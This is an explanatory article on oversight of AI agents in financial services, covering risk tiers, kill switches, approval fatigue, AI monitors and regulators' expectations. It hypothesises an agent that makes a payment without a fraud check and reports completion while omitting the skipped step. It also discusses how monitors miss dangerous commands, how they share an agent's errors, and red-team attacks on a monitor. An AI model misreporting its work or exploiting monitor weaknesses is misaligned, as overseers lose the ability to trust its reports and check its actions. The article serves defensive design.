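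Some actions are too risky to give to an agent. Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, scored each type of internal IT request by how much harm an error could do, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own, and a reviewer audits a selection of them every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

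A firm can also widen an agent's permissions gradually. GovTech, the Singapore agency that builds digital government services, at first restricted its coding agents to its own staff and low-risk systems, according to Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*. This limited the possible damage while GovTech built logging and monitoring for a wider launch. The wealth manager could start with withdrawals under £1,000.

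If an agent goes wrong anyway, someone has to be able to stop it quickly. In August 2012, trading software at Knight Capital, a US broker, sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million. The software was not an AI agent, but the case shows how much a firm can lose when it is slow to stop an automated system. The SEC later found that, before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails pointing to the fault, but nobody acted on them.

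The people on duty therefore need authority to stop the agent without first asking a manager. The switch should work outside the agent, by cancelling its login and blocking its instructions at the payment system. Staff also need a list of unfinished tasks, because if the agent stops between the sale and the payment, the client's £30,000 is left in cash, and she may be relying on it to arrive that day. IMDA also suggests that software should refuse an action by default if the person who must approve it can't be reached.

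### Checking the work as well as the report

After the payment, separate software can read the balances directly from the firm's account system and the bank's records. If the approved plan named the ordinary account, that account should be £30,000 lower, the ISA should be unchanged, and the bank should show one payment. This check would catch a duplicate payment, a failed sale, or a withdrawal from an account the plan didn't name.

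Checking the balances against the plan can't catch a mistake in the plan. If the approver accepted a plan that wrongly named the ISA, the balances will match it. Someone or something still has to compare the plan with the client's email.

The agent's own report is a poor substitute for either check. IMDA warns that the reasoning a model writes out as it works may not faithfully explain what it did. The final report may also leave out a step that failed.

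If the wealth manager's fraud-warning service is offline when the agent reaches step 2, the agent might make the payment anyway and report that the withdrawal is complete, without mentioning the missing check. The firm can prevent this by setting the payment system to hold the money until it receives a result directly from the fraud-warning service. The firm should still ask the agent to list anything it skipped, because the list may reveal problems that no rule covers. However, an empty list is only weak evidence that the agent skipped nothing.

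### Approval fatigue

People who must approve every step an AI takes stop paying close attention to the requests, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by default asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files.

Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. It is as hard to interpret as an adviser's low override rate.

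In Anthropic's experiment, a research company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

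Anthropic sells the product, and the testers may have cared less than a banker would about a real payment because they weren't working on their own projects. The announcement also doesn't report how many safe commands the automated check blocked in the test. But the fall during a session fits experiments where people miss more targets when targets are rare, and an adviser approving a long queue of withdrawals could easily show the same pattern.

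Frequent permission requests also encourage people to switch them off. At some point, 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed the permission system or clicked "don't ask again" for a powerful type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed.

Users rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent showed them. Many probably wanted the work done differently, so this figure doesn't measure how many errors they caught. It does suggest that people read plans more carefully than single commands. Plans arrive less often, and they show what the agent is trying to achieve.

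Requiring fewer, better-chosen approvals can give staff time to check each one properly. If the wealth manager's agent handles 400 withdrawals a month and staff approve all five steps of each, they must answer 2,000 requests, which takes about 17 hours at 30 seconds each. In the same time, they could spend ten minutes on each of the 100 riskiest withdrawals, such as those with large sums, new bank details or an unclear choice of account. Ten minutes is enough to read the client's email and phone her.

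The other 300 withdrawals would go ahead without a person's approval, so some errors would reach clients before anyone noticed. The firm could defend this only if its limits kept those errors small, its balance checks found most of them quickly, and it could restore affected clients to the position they were in before the error. It would also need to review a sample of the 300, since its rule for choosing the riskiest cases might be wrong.

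The wording of an approval request matters too. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear and, for high-risk actions, a written reason from the approver. "Approve sale order 88213?" gives an adviser nothing to check. A better request would let the adviser see the mistake in seconds: "Sell £30,000 from the ISA. The client wrote 'my investment account', and she also has an ordinary investment account."

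Anthropic has since made the automated check the default for many customers. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### When one AI system monitors another

A busy agent produces more activity than people can read. If a larger firm's agents complete 10,000 twenty-step tasks a month, they log 200,000 steps. Reading each for 30 seconds would take almost 1,700 hours, or the full-time work of about eleven people. An AI monitor can read every entry as it appears, then pause the agent or alert a person. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, explains that a monitor can look for ordinary mistakes as well as unauthorised actions. OpenAI already monitors the full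 activity of GPT-6 Astra and similar models when it uses them internally.

Nevertheless, AISI concluded in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. A firm should therefore retest its monitor whenever it upgrades the agent.

The main weakness of an AI monitor is that, like a model judge, it may make the same mistakes as the system it checks. If the agent takes "my investment account" to mean the ISA, a monitor that reads the same email may do the same. Text in an email that misdirects the agent could also misdirect the monitor.

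A person who sees only what the monitor saw may not add much protection. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught six (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated monitor missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. Requiring approval from both the monitor and a tester would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%. Six is a small number, but the difference in rates suggests that the commands the monitor missed were also harder for people to spot.

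Monitors can improve with testing. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking Anthropic's check with artificial examples. After Anthropic revised the check, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Because the attacks were deliberate, the result is weak evidence of how often a monitor would miss an accidental mix-up between two accounts.

For work at this volume, an AI monitor is a better choice than a tired person clicking through requests, but having one is a poor reason to loosen the other controls. A spending limit doesn't interpret the client's email, so it can't repeat the agent's misreading. The firm can also give the monitor information that the agent didn't use, such as the client's past withdrawals, and have people read a random sample of complete tasks that the monitor passed. The monitor should be able to stop an action but not raise a limit, because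 otherwise a mistake it shares with the agent could defeat both the monitor and the limit.

### What regulators expect

*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, by FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, Greg Ruppert, lists six types of agents that US brokers are beginning to explore. The errors in the last column are hypothetical.

| Type of agent | What it does | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational | Interprets a request and carries it out across several systems | Changes the wrong client's address |
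| Software development | Writes, tests and fixes code | Deletes live data |
| Fraud detection and prevention | Runs routine fraud checks and escalates cases | Freezes an honest client's account |
| Trade and money-laundering surveillance | Monitors trading and alerts for misconduct | Dismisses a real case of insider trading |
| Process automation | Runs business procedures across several systems | Copies one wrong entry into hundreds of files |
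| Trade execution | Analyses markets, forms strategies and trades | Buys ten times the intended amount |

Ruppert notes that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. An experienced clerk might wonder why a client who has never withdrawn money from her ISA suddenly wants to take out £30,000, even though no written procedure tells him to ask.

In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA suggests that brokers consider how to monitor an AI agent's system access and data handling, where to put a human in the loop, how to track the agent's actions and decisions, and how to restrict its behaviour. These suggestions create no new duties, but following them could help a broker show that its supervisory system is reasonably designed.

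Singapore's framework is more detailed. The government launched it in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA added the case studies in May. Its four parts cover limiting risks in advance, making people accountable, using technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. It applies to every industry, so a bank would read it alongside the financial regulator's own guidelines. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

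IMDA also advises organisations to audit the people who approve an agent's actions, for example by tracking how often they reject requests and how quickly they respond. Very fast approvals are a more useful warning sign than a low rejection rate.

The FCA published its statement on agents on 24 November 2026. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. It expects regulated firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks this creates, and which controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress. To test its controls under stress, the wealth manager might switch the agent off on a busy afternoon and see whether staff can finish its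 work.

*UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company that supplies such an agent may need FCA authorisation, even if it calls itself a technology provider. A firm should check whether its supplier needs authorisation before it connects the agent to client accounts. In separate examples of good and poor practice, the FCA has also said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

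The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who use their own agents. A firm will need to establish that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, and what the agent may do. It must also decide whether to accept payments ordered by an agent. If the client's own agent had requested the £30,000, it might have named the ISA by mistake. The wealth manager's plan would then match the request, and the approver could discover the error only by asking the client.
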